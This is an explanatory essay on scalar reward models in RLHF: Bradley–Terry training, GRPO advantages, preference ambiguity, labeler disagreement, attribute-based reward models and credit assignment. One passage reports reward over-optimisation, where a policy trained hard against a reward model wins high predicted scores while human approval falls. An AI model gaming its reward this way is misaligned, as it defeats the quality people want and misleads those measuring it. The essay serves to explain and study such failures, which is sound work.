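# Why scalar reward models struggle with open-ended tasks

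## How a scalar reward model is trained and used

A scalar reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number representing how good the answer is. AI developers use these networks to train language models. The language model being trained, called the policy, generates answers. The reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) because the reward model is itself trained on human judgements.

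Developers train reward models because many tasks have no answer key. A program can compare a sum with the known result or run code through its tests, and a reward based on such a check is called a verifiable reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example of a task that can't be checked this way. In February 2025, Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and got two quite different poems. No fact settles which is better. Writing poems, research reports, advice and short stories are open-ended tasks, which have many acceptable answers and no mechanical test of which is best. For these tasks, the reward model's score serves as a proxy reward, a computable substitute for the true reward, which is the quality people want.

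### Origins

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train simulated robots and game-playing programs on goals that nobody knew how to write as a formula. A person may recognise a backflip, for example, without being able to specify one in terms of joint angles. So the researchers showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A network learned to predict the choices, and the robot trained on the predictions. About an hour of human time was enough to teach it a backflip. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of marks out of ten because comparisons were easier for people to give in some settings and just as useful for learning.

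Three years later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) applied the idea to summaries of Reddit posts. Labelers compared model-written summaries with human-written reference summaries. They preferred those from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human comparisons 61% of the time, and those from a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate reference summaries, 43% of the time.

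*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) then extended the recipe from one task to the varied prompts OpenAI's customers submitted. It produced InstructGPT, and the method became famous with ChatGPT later that year. About 46% of the prompts used to train the reward model asked for free generation, such as a short story about a bear who befriends a seal, and another 11% asked for brainstorming. Closed questions, where the answer lies in a supplied text, made up under 3%. Open-ended tasks were therefore the main use of scalar reward models in chatbots from the beginning.

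*Open Rubric System* (2026) proposes an alternative to scalar reward models, but still describes them as the standard way to supply a reward in RLHF.

### From preference pairs to scores

A scalar reward model is trained on preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label recording which one a person preferred. Ouyang and colleagues collected pairs faster by asking each labeler to rank four to nine answers at once. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking produced between six and 36.

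A label of this kind holds no number, and the reward model has to produce one. The bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength p, and that item A wins a comparison against item B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). If one writes each strength as e^r, so that the score r can be any number, positive or negative, the formula becomes:

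P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Training searches for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair the network pays a penalty, or loss:

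loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the network gives one goldfish poem a score of 3 and the other a score of 2. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a reader picks the first poem 73% of the time. If the labeler picked it, the loss is 0.31. With a gap of 2, the predicted probability rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. With equal scores, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the labeler picked the poem that the network scored one point lower, the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the loss. The size of the adjustment equals the probability that the network assigns to the wrong outcome, which is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.27 when the correct poem leads by 1, and 0.12 when it leads by 2, so pairs that the network already orders correctly with confidence have little further influence on it.

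Adding 100 to both scores gives the poems 103 and 102, but the gap is still 1, so the probability and the loss don't change. Because the scores have no natural zero, Stiennon and colleagues had to choose one. They shifted the finished model's scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. Both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, so one could even add 100 to the score of every answer to the goldfish prompt, and to no others, without changing the loss on any pair. The training objective therefore doesn't make a 3 for a poem equivalent to a 3 for a legal memo.

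The size of a gap reflects how predictably readers choose one answer over the other, which may differ from how much better that answer is. Suppose two reports are identical except for one glaring typo. If 95 readers out of 100 choose the clean copy, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 95/5, or about 2.9. Two very different stories that split readers evenly get a gap of 0. Meta's Llama 2 team tried to account for the strength of preference by subtracting a margin from the gap inside the loss, with a larger margin when the labeler had marked one answer as much better. Lambert reports that the Llama 3 team removed the margin after seeing diminishing gains from it at larger scale, and that the usual practice is to record only which answer the labeler preferred and discard how strongly.

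The Bradley–Terry model also idealises how people choose. Under its formula, mistakes become vanishingly rare as the gap between the two rewards grows, but real raters misclick and lose attention at a roughly constant rate, however obvious the choice. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 95%. The standard reward-model loss for language models has no such correction.

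### The network

Developers rarely build a reward model from nothing. They start with a language model, usually one that has already learned to follow instructions. Such a model reads text as a string of tokens (words or parts of words) and computes for each token a long list of numbers, the hidden state, from which a final layer predicts the next token. Ouyang and colleagues removed that final layer and made the network output a single number instead. The replacement, a linear head, multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results:

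r = w · h + b

where h is the hidden state of the last token, w the list of weights and b a constant. If the hidden state has 4,096 entries, the head adds just 4,097 numbers to a network with billions of them. Training usually adjusts the body of the network as well, so most of what the model learns about quality ends up there and not in the head. The head reads the last token because a language model of this type works from left to right. Only at the end can a hidden state reflect the entire answer.

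A reward model is a powerful model trained on labels that carry little information, so it often overfits. Lambert says that it is usually trained on the data only once. Ouyang and colleagues found that even one pass caused overfitting when they shuffled all their pairs together, since each answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together prevented this and saved computation, because the network had to read each answer only once. They also kept the reward model at 6 billion parameters, partly because training at 175 billion could be unstable.

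The network receives only texts and labels, so it has to infer what makes a response good. The labelers may have had written guidelines, and Ouyang and colleagues gave theirs detailed ones, but the network isn't given those criteria.

### Two uses of the score

The simpler use is best-of-n. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The policy doesn't change. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling or squaring them all (if they are positive) would select the same answer.

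Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights, and it leans on the scores much harder. Stiennon and colleagues gave the policy the following reward for an answer y to a prompt x:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_start(y|x)]

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy now writes answer y to prompt x, and π_start(y|x) is that probability before reinforcement learning began. The constant β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for changing. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become 148 times (about e^5) as likely loses half a point, which a higher reward score has to offset. Averaged over the answers that the policy writes, the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_start(y|x) is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.

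Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. They also tested the effect of optimising the score more strongly. Labelers liked the summaries better at first, but then their approval fell while the predicted approval stayed high. Eventually, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. This effect, called reward over-optimisation, is why a reward model that looks accurate on a fixed test set can still be a poor training objective.

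The two OpenAI projects ran their reinforcement learning with an algorithm called PPO, which needs an additional network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect at each point in the text. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced a cheaper method that many later projects on open-ended tasks have adopted or modified. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, has the policy write a group of G answers to one prompt and uses the group as its own yardstick. The quantity that drives training is the advantage of answer i:

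A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores are spread. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. In the basic version every token of an answer gets the same advantage. GRPO keeps the KL penalty, but as a separate term in the training objective and not as a deduction from each answer's reward.

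If four reports score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 1.87, so the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. (The exact figures depend on how the standard deviation is computed, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. Dividing by G − 1 instead of G gives the best report 1.39.) Adding 100 to all four scores doesn't change the advantages, because the mean also rises by 100. In this respect the method suits reward models well, since their scores are only meaningful relative to other answers to the same prompt, as *DeepSeekMath* also observes.

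Dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate small differences in score. Scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06 yield practically the same advantages as 1, 2, 3 and 6. Four reports with nearly equal scores therefore change the policy about as much as four with very different scores, and if the small differences are noise, the policy trains on noise. The variant Dr. GRPO omits the division. Lambert sees a drawback in that too, since a prompt on which only one answer in the group succeeds may be the most useful for training, and the division amplifies its effect.

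### Three properties that often travel together

Critics of scalar reward models usually compare them with another way of grading answers. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to grade or compare answers. A generative reward model is a language model trained to judge answers, and it writes out a verdict, often after writing its reasoning. A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, that a judge uses to check an answer.

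Comparisons between these methods tend to treat "scalar reward model" as one thing, when the standard version combines three separable properties. Its output is one number. Its supervision is pairwise. And its criteria are implicit in its weights, where nobody can read them off. The properties come apart in practice:

| Method | Output | Learns from | Where the criteria are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard scalar reward model | One number per answer | Preference pairs | In the weights |
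| Outcome reward model | Probability that the answer is correct | Single answers marked right or wrong | In the weights |
| Generative reward model trained on preferences | Written reasoning, then a verdict | Preference pairs | Partly in the written reasoning |
| LLM judge with a weighted rubric | One number, summed over the criteria | No preference pairs of its own | In the rubric, as interpreted by the judge |

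*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example of the generative row, a judge trained to reason in writing before it chooses between two answers. During training, the judge received a reward of 1 when its choice matched the preference label, 0 when it did not, and −1 when it broke the required format. Although it writes out its reasoning, it learned from the same kind of preference pairs that a scalar model uses.

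Rubrics also come in several forms. *MatrixReward* (2026) tests some methods that use a rubric to score each answer alone, and others that derive the reward from comparisons between answers. The standard GRPO formula takes only one reward, r_i, per answer, so a rubric with several criteria has to be reduced to a single number. In its survey of this work, *EvoRS* (2026) reports that the criteria have become steadily more adaptive, while the procedures that turn them into a reward have mostly stayed the same. Any objection to using a single number as the reward therefore applies to most rubric rewards too.

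### The three complaints

The complaint that scalar scores are opaque covers two faults, and a reward model could have one without the other. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) notes that a score indicates that one answer is preferred but not why, and that because the score is only relative, it is hard to choose a threshold above which an answer counts as good. The reasons are missing because the criteria are implicit, and the threshold is missing because the supervision is pairwise, as the experiment of adding 100 showed.

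Critics complain that scalar reward models need too much data. Wu and colleagues write of "massive amounts of high-quality supervision". Measurement can settle this claim because it is about quantity, but only if the comparison counts all the preference data used for both the scalar model and the generative judge.

The remaining complaint, coarseness, is the most common and the vaguest. *Open Rubric System* states that a scalar "inevitably compresses heterogeneous preferences into a single number". In these arguments, coarseness refers to three different things, none of which is the number of possible scores. A linear head can output far more values than the ten available to an LLM judge that marks out of ten.

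A scalar reward is coarse *across qualities* because it combines accuracy, structure, originality and tone into one number. A dull but accurate report and a lively one with two errors can both score 2.4, and the policy receives no information about which quality was lacking.

A scalar reward is coarse *across the text* because one score covers the whole answer. Stiennon and colleagues rewarded only the complete summary, which was under 48 tokens long. In a 3,000-word report, basic GRPO gives each token in a paragraph with an invented statistic the same advantage as each token in the best paragraph.

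Coarseness *across the range of quality* means the score separates bad answers from decent ones but fails to separate decent answers from excellent ones. This matters most late in training, when the policy no longer writes bad answers and all its answers fall in the range where the score is least able to tell them apart.

Fixing one of these problems can leave the others unsolved. A judge that gives a story six separate scores still doesn't identify which scene failed, and it may give the same scores to a competent story and a superb one.

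## Many qualities in one number

*Open Rubric System* calls the scalar score an "information bottleneck", mostly because of what preference labels leave out. A label records which answer won, but not whether accuracy, structure or style decided it. The reward model has to infer the reason from many labels, and if it infers wrongly, it will reward the wrong quality when it scores new answers.

### What a preference label leaves out

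A label with two possible values carries at most one bit of information, which is the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose outcomes were equally likely. Suppose a labeler marks reports out of ten for accuracy and for style, and prefers the report with the higher weighted average. Report A has 8 for accuracy and 4 for style, and report B has 5 for both. The labeler picks A. Here is how two different sets of weights score these reports and two others:

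| Weights (accuracy / style) | A (8, 4) | B (5, 5) | C (9, 2) | D (6, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 7.6 | 5.0 | 8.3 | 6.2 |

Both rows rank A above B, so both fit the label. But the equal weights rank D above C, and the accuracy-heavy weights reverse that order. Any accuracy weight above 0.25 fits the label, so the label rules out only a quarter of the possible range. The order of C and D flips at two-thirds, which is within the range that remains.

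More labels narrow the range of possible weights. A label on C and D, for example, would show whether the weight is above or below two-thirds. If the weights never changed and labelers made no mistakes, each well-chosen pair could halve the remaining range, and ten pairs would fix the weight to within about a thousandth. One-bit labels therefore slow learning but don't prevent it. The harder problem is that the right weights change from prompt to prompt, so a label on two legal memos provides little information about how to weigh the qualities of two poems.

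*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) represents an answer's qualities as a list of numbers z and the importance of each quality as a list of weights w. A scalar model ideally learns a reward close to w · z. The weights depend on the prompt and even on the two answers being compared. On a factual question, for example, accuracy counts for far more than politeness.

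They call the missing information "causal ambiguity" and find it at two levels. In a single comparison, the label doesn't show which quality decided the outcome, so the model relies on patterns from similar examples. Across a whole dataset, if most of the winning answers happen to be detailed or polite, the model may learn to score detail and politeness higher on all prompts, including those where neither mattered.

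They conclude that scalar models suit only surface qualities that matter everywhere, such as style. Their own results don't support so strong a conclusion. Averaged over their preference benchmarks, a single-score model with 8 billion parameters (Skywork-Reward) picked the better answer 68.7% of the time, compared with 64.8% for their own generative judge of similar size. A large set of labels evidently resolves much of the ambiguity.

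### Why one number can be enough

A strong objection to the bottleneck argument is that one number per answer can exactly reproduce a reader's ranking of the answers to a prompt, provided the ranking is what economists call complete and transitive. Complete means that the reader can compare any two answers, calling one better or declaring a tie. Transitive means that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. The result holds for any set of answers that can be put in a list, as all finite texts can.

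To prove this, list the answers in any order and attach 1/2 to the first, 1/4 to the second, 1/8 to the third, and so on. Then score each answer by adding the fractions attached to every answer the reader ranks below it. If the reader prefers A to B, then B and everything below it rank below A, so A's total is higher. Tied answers get equal totals.

Nothing in this proof limits how many qualities the reader considers or how the reader combines them. The reader can insist on accuracy in a memo and on wit in a limerick, because the ranking is separate for each prompt and a reward model reads the prompt as well as the answer. In symbols, the reward can be

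r(x, y) = w(x) · z(x, y)

where the weights w vary with the prompt x and the output is still a single number. That number doesn't describe the answer, but it can carry the reader's verdict on it.

Reinforcement learning needs a single number for each answer, as the GRPO formula showed. If a policy can make a story livelier only by making it less coherent, something has to determine how much coherence is worth giving up. In the *Open Rubric System* method, a judge compares each answer with a reference answer from the same group on each criterion, and a weighted average of the verdicts sets this trade-off.

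The theorem guarantees that the scores are in the right order, but not that the gaps between them are meaningful. Reinforcement learning uses those gaps, while best-of-n uses only the order. The theorem also shows only that a suitable number exists, not that preference pairs are enough to find it.

So the objection is right that one number can reflect many qualities. But this doesn't recover the information the label left out or determine how the weights should vary with the prompt. And when the people who provide the labels disagree, there may be no single ranking to represent.

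### Preferences that form a cycle

The theorem also fails for a single reader whose preferences aren't transitive. Suppose a reader judges stories on plot, prose and humour, and prefers whichever of two stories wins on at least two of them:

| Story | Plot | Prose | Humour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

B beats A on prose and humour, C beats B on plot and humour, and A beats C on plot and prose, so the reader prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. No scalar model can match all three preferences, because it would have to score B above A, C above B and A above C. With equal numbers of labels on each pair, Bradley–Terry training can do no better than give all three stories the same score and predict a 50% chance for each choice, even though the reader's choices are perfectly predictable.

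*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong et al., 2024) lists the inability to represent cyclic preferences among the known weaknesses of the Bradley–Terry model, but doesn't measure how often real preferences form cycles. One alternative is a pairwise preference model, which reads both answers together and predicts the winner without scoring either alone. On RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with a known winner, the paper reports a score of 85.7 for such a model and 83.6 for a Bradley–Terry model, both built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Because RewardBench marks each pair separately, this gap can't show whether cycles were the reason.

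A developer using a pairwise model also needs a rule for handling cycles. If each of three stories loses to one of the others, the comparisons alone don't determine which story to train towards.

### Pooling people who disagree

A majority vote among three readers produces the same cycle if one cares only about plot, one only about prose and one only about humour, even though each reader is consistent. Reward models nearly always learn from many labelers at once, and their input doesn't identify who gave which label.

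*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyzes how Bradley–Terry training handles such a mixture. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't in the model's input, such as who the labeler was or what instructions they had. Its main theorem is that training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how often it beats the others on average. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give any answer any score, with a mild penalty on extreme scores. Real training only approximates these conditions.

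This can go wrong, for example, in a vote where five labelers rank three answers. Three labelers rank them A, B, C from best to worst, and the other two rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, but B has the highest average because everyone places it above C. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these percentages, with C's score set at 0, gives A about 1.24 and B about 1.55. The fitted model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, although the labelers chose A over B 60% of the time. Without C in the data, A would have scored higher than B. The ranking of two answers can depend on what else the labelers compared them with.

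Labelers could exploit this too. If the three who like A best pretended to like B least, A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count is known to give voters this incentive.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one answer. In the researchers' example, users of a college-admissions chatbot say whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 point each because the information is a slight nuisance, while the other 20% gain 20 points each. Mentioning the grant then gains an average of 3.2 points per user. But 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so Bradley–Terry training scores the answer without it about 1.39 higher.

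A better algorithm can't always fix this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that sees only comparisons, even an unlimited number of them, can recover the average-benefit ranking in every case. This would include a judge that writes out its reasoning, if comparisons are its only evidence of what people want. Fitting a model to numerical ratings by least squares would recover the average, provided that the ratings measure benefit on a common scale. They also prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by average benefit if the disagreement behaves like random noise with the same distribution for every answer. The ranking can be wrong when disagreement follows real differences between people or between instructions.

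They tested this on a public Anthropic dataset in which half the labels record which answer was more helpful and the other half which was less harmful. They trained reward models on the helpfulness labels, the harmlessness labels, or both. They then used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The model trained on helpfulness alone did so 52% of the time, the one trained on harmlessness alone 4%, and the one trained on both 25%. However, the harmlessness model identified the more helpful answer only about half the time, as often as random guessing would.

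Their remedy is to predict a range of possible scores for each answer, so that a wide range signals hidden disagreement. They then ranked answers by a pessimistic score near the bottom of the range. In the better of two versions, this cut the jailbreak figure to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. Ranking by the same model's average score gave a jailbreak figure of 32%, worse than the standard model's, so the gain depended on using the pessimistic score. That score is still one number, but it takes account of disagreement that an average conceals. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* also predicts a distribution, over a fixed set of ratings, where two separate peaks could reveal two camps of labelers.

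Many developers filter disagreement out of their preference data. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) report in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that when NVIDIA researchers collected preferences on about 10,000 pairs of responses, agreement between annotators was 0.489, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers kept the three most similar judgements on each pair, dropped the 10% of pairs where even those were far apart, and left out another 22% where the judgements roughly cancelled out. Agreement rose to 0.878. This filtering removes careless labels, but for stories and advice it presumably also removes many pairs on which sensible readers differ.

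### Scoring each quality separately

When labels don't show which quality mattered, the direct remedy is to have raters score each answer on several attributes and train the reward model to predict every score. Wang, Xiong and colleagues built such a model, called ArmoRM, with 19 attributes taken from eight existing datasets. They wanted to keep the size of the difference between two answers, which pairwise labels discard. An answer rated 5 against one rated 1 gets the same label as a 3 against a 2.

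ArmoRM starts from a finished Bradley–Terry reward model. The researchers froze that network and added a linear layer that outputs 19 marks per answer. A small second network, the gate, reads only the prompt and produces 19 weights, none of them negative, that add up to 1. It can put a large weight on safety when the prompt invites a dangerous answer, and very little when the prompt asks for help with algebra. Most of the marks tended to rise with an answer's verbosity, so the researchers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity mark from each, choosing the multiple λ that brought the correlation to zero. The final reward is:

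R(x, y) = Σ g_i(x) · [r_i(x, y) − λ_i · r_verbosity(x, y)]

where g_i(x) is the gate's weight for attribute i and r_i(x, y) is the predicted mark. The output is a scalar reward whose weights vary with the prompt, as the representation argument allows.

The researchers trained the gate that sets the weights on ordinary preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, so its training data has the same ambiguity as the example of reports A and B. The problem is smaller here because the gate has to produce only 19 weights for each prompt, rather than learn a whole notion of quality.

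ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench. The Bradley–Terry model it started from scored 83.6, and an NVIDIA reward model more than forty times ArmoRM's size scored 89.3. ArmoRM improved most over its starting model on the harder chat questions (from 65.1 to 76.8) and on reasoning (from 86.4 to 97.3), while its score on easy chat fell slightly. But it was also trained on eight sets of ratings and ten sets of preference pairs, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of attributes from the benefit of more data.

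ArmoRM hasn't kept its lead over single-score models either. In the 2026 comparison in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, it averaged 65.7%, three points behind the single-score Skywork model of the same size. Again, the two models had different training data.

### What attribute ratings cost and add

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets give a better idea of the labor involved. Raters mark each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, so judging a pair takes ten marks instead of the single choice needed for a preference label. The original *HelpSteer* (2023) has about 37,000 rated samples. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used about 1,000 annotators. At least three of them marked each answer, and two more did so when the first three disagreed badly. About half of the annotations were discarded, leaving 10,681 prompts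 with two answers each.

Even after this effort, annotators agreed much more on some attributes than on others. On the same scale from chance to perfect agreement, helpfulness and correctness reached about 0.79, verbosity 0.55, and coherence and complexity only 0.43. Correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.94, so asking about both added little. Verbosity and complexity were nearly unrelated to helpfulness, which at least lets a model learn that a longer answer isn't automatically better.

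The team then had to turn the marks back into a single number to train a policy. They used a fixed formula:

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

The researchers chose these weights because they best separated good answers from bad ones on RewardBench prompts. The same weights apply to every prompt, so correctness counts most even for a poem about a goldfish, and originality isn't among the attributes. Despite the heavy weight on correctness, the policy's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, fell from 60% to 56% after reinforcement learning with PPO on this reward. The researchers suspect that the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions.

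Reward models trained on HelpSteer2 did very well for such a small dataset, and the team credited both the richer ratings and the quality of the data. *HelpSteer2-Preference* tested whether the richer ratings helped. Annotators had rated each answer in a pair and stated which they preferred and how strongly, so the researchers could train different kinds of reward model on the same prompts and answers, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

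| Training signal | RewardBench | Harder chat questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings on five attributes | 92.4 | 85.5 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| Preference pairs, standard Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 80.3 |
| Preference pairs, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| Helpfulness ratings first, then strength-weighted pairs | 93.7 | 85.7 |

This is the most direct test of the attribute idea, and it gives the idea little support. Adding the four other attributes made the overall score slightly lower than training on helpfulness alone, though the score on the harder chat questions rose slightly. Multiplying each pair's loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference made Bradley–Terry training almost as good as training on the ratings. The researchers concluded that the format of the labels matters less than using all the information in them.

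Ratings and comparisons each captured information that the other missed. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. That would explain why training on both gave the best result. All the models tested output one number except the one trained on five attributes, so the differences among the single-number models come from the labels and how training used them.

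RewardBench is now a weak guide to any of this. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) drops it because the best models scored above 95% and because some of its pairs contain giveaways, such as right and wrong maths answers in different formats. The paper's own dataset has more than 40,000 samples from over 6,400 annotators, who rated how strongly they preferred one response and explained why in one or two sentences.

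### From fixed attributes to written feedback

A fixed list of attributes suits tasks where everyone knows in advance what matters. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* argues that for role-play or open conversation, it's hard to choose the attributes and their weights beforehand, and harder still to find ones that suit every prompt. A natural next step is to take the criteria from what people wrote about each answer.

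Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, did this with paragraphs of feedback that annotators had written on about 40,000 pairs of answers. A language model turned each paragraph into yes-or-no principles, such as whether the code is readable, and had to cite the words that supported each one. The researchers preferred yes or no to a five-point scale because people disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4, and even more about what separates "concise" from "very concise". The reward model then learned to predict whether an answer satisfies a stated principle, so it is clear what each label refers to.

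The researchers kept only about 100,000 of the 1.2 million principles the language model extracted, mainly because they required every annotator of an answer to have raised much the same point. When three volunteers checked a sample, their majority verdict agreed with the extracted principle 89% of the time. The remaining principles cover 1,414 distinct criteria, compared with HelpSteer's five, but requiring agreement again removes points that only one annotator noticed.

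Wang, Zeng and colleagues report that models trained this way can beat Bradley–Terry models on matched data, with top scores of 86.2% on RM-Bench and 81.4% on JudgeBench. Both benchmarks mostly test correctness, as the researchers note, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the models judge stories or advice. A user who cares about several principles must still decide how to weigh them, as with rubrics.

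Another approach keeps the attribute ratings but uses them only to help a single-score model. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) observed that attribute models are often weak because good ratings are scarce, while preference pairs are plentiful. They first trained a single-score model and an attribute model separately and combined their scores. The combined score resisted over-optimisation better than two earlier remedies in reinforcement learning on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. But it did worse than the single-score model alone in best-of-n, because the weak attribute model made the combined score worse.

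They then trained one network with two output layers, one learning from preference pairs and the other from HelpSteer2 ratings. This network beat all the alternatives they tried in both settings, although a larger reward model, rather than people, judged the quality of the answers. Using only the single-score output worked about as well as averaging it with the attribute scores. The ratings had improved what the shared network learned about answers, so the policy could benefit from them through a single score.

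## One score for a long answer

Even a reward that weighs every quality correctly reaches the policy as a single number, after the last token of the answer. As *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes, that number doesn't show which tokens contributed to the result. Researchers call the task of working this out credit assignment. Basic GRPO handles it crudely, by giving every token in an answer the same advantage. Suppose the policy writes four reports on the same question:

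| Report | Contents | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Excellent, except for one paragraph with an invented statistic | 2 | +1.41 |
| B | Strong opening, weak conclusion | 1 | 0 |
| C | Weak opening, strong conclusion | 1 | 0 |
| D | Poor, except for one excellent paragraph | 0 | −1.41 |

The mean score is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.71. Every token of report A gets an advantage of +1.41, so training makes the invented statistic more likely along with the rest of the report. It also makes the excellent paragraph in report D less likely. Reports B and C have no effect, although a reader could learn from them how to write an opening and a conclusion.

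PPO can locate errors better with the same scores because it has an extra network that estimates the final reward. If that estimate falls from 1.2 to 0.8 when the invented statistic appears, PPO can assign −0.4 to that passage. But the network has to learn from final scores alone which passages predict a lower reward. GRPO has no such network, so it can't locate errors this way.

### Why the errors average out

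The usual reply is that training reinforced the invented statistic only because it happened to appear in a good report, and that in other groups it will appear in worse reports. If the reward model detects the error at all, reports containing it will score lower on average than similar reports without it, and training will eventually make it less likely.

This can be shown for the plain policy gradient, the method underlying both PPO and GRPO. For each sampled report, paragraph t contributes this term to the update:

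R · ∇ log π(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

Here R is the report's reward, and the rest is the direction in which to change the policy's weights to make paragraph y_t more likely, given the prompt x and the paragraphs before it. Suppose R is the sum of the values of all the paragraphs. The values of earlier paragraphs contribute nothing on average. They are already fixed when the policy writes paragraph t, and the probabilities of all possible next paragraphs must add up to 1, so the pushes towards some and away from others cancel out. The values of later paragraphs contribute only to the extent that paragraph t makes them better or worse, for example by defining a term they rely on, and it deserves credit for that. (GRPO divides by the standard deviation and limits the size of each update, so for GRPO the argument is only approximate.)

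So the average update is right, but each update is noisy, and the noise grows with length. Suppose a report has ten paragraphs, and in half of its reports the policy puts an invented statistic in one paragraph, which lowers the total score by 1 point. The scores of the other nine paragraphs vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, so together they add noise with a standard deviation of 3 to the total. For the 1-point effect to be twice its standard error, it takes 72 reports with the statistic and 72 without. With 100 paragraphs per report, it takes 792 of each. The noise is even larger if the paragraphs of a report tend to be good or bad together.

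Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved a more general version of the reply. They consider a learner that sees only the total reward of each answer, and fits a reward function for single steps whose sums match those totals as closely as possible. When the learner uses this function to estimate how well a policy performs, its error is at most of the order of

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n)

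where H is the number of steps, n the number of answers, |R| the number of reward functions under consideration and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. C measures how well the recorded answers cover the situations that the new policy would encounter. To keep this bound constant, n must grow with the cube of H, so doubling the length could require eight times as many answers. That is expensive, but the cost doesn't grow exponentially, as researchers had feared. The theorem also extends to preference pairs that follow the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that an answer's true reward is a sum over its steps, which is doubtful for a report that one false claim can ruin.

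A theorem of this kind does not rule out large practical differences. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) finds that labeling each step of a chain of reasoning reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of about 6.7 for 20-step chains and 21.7 for 100-step chains, and argues that this is compatible with the result of Jia and colleagues.

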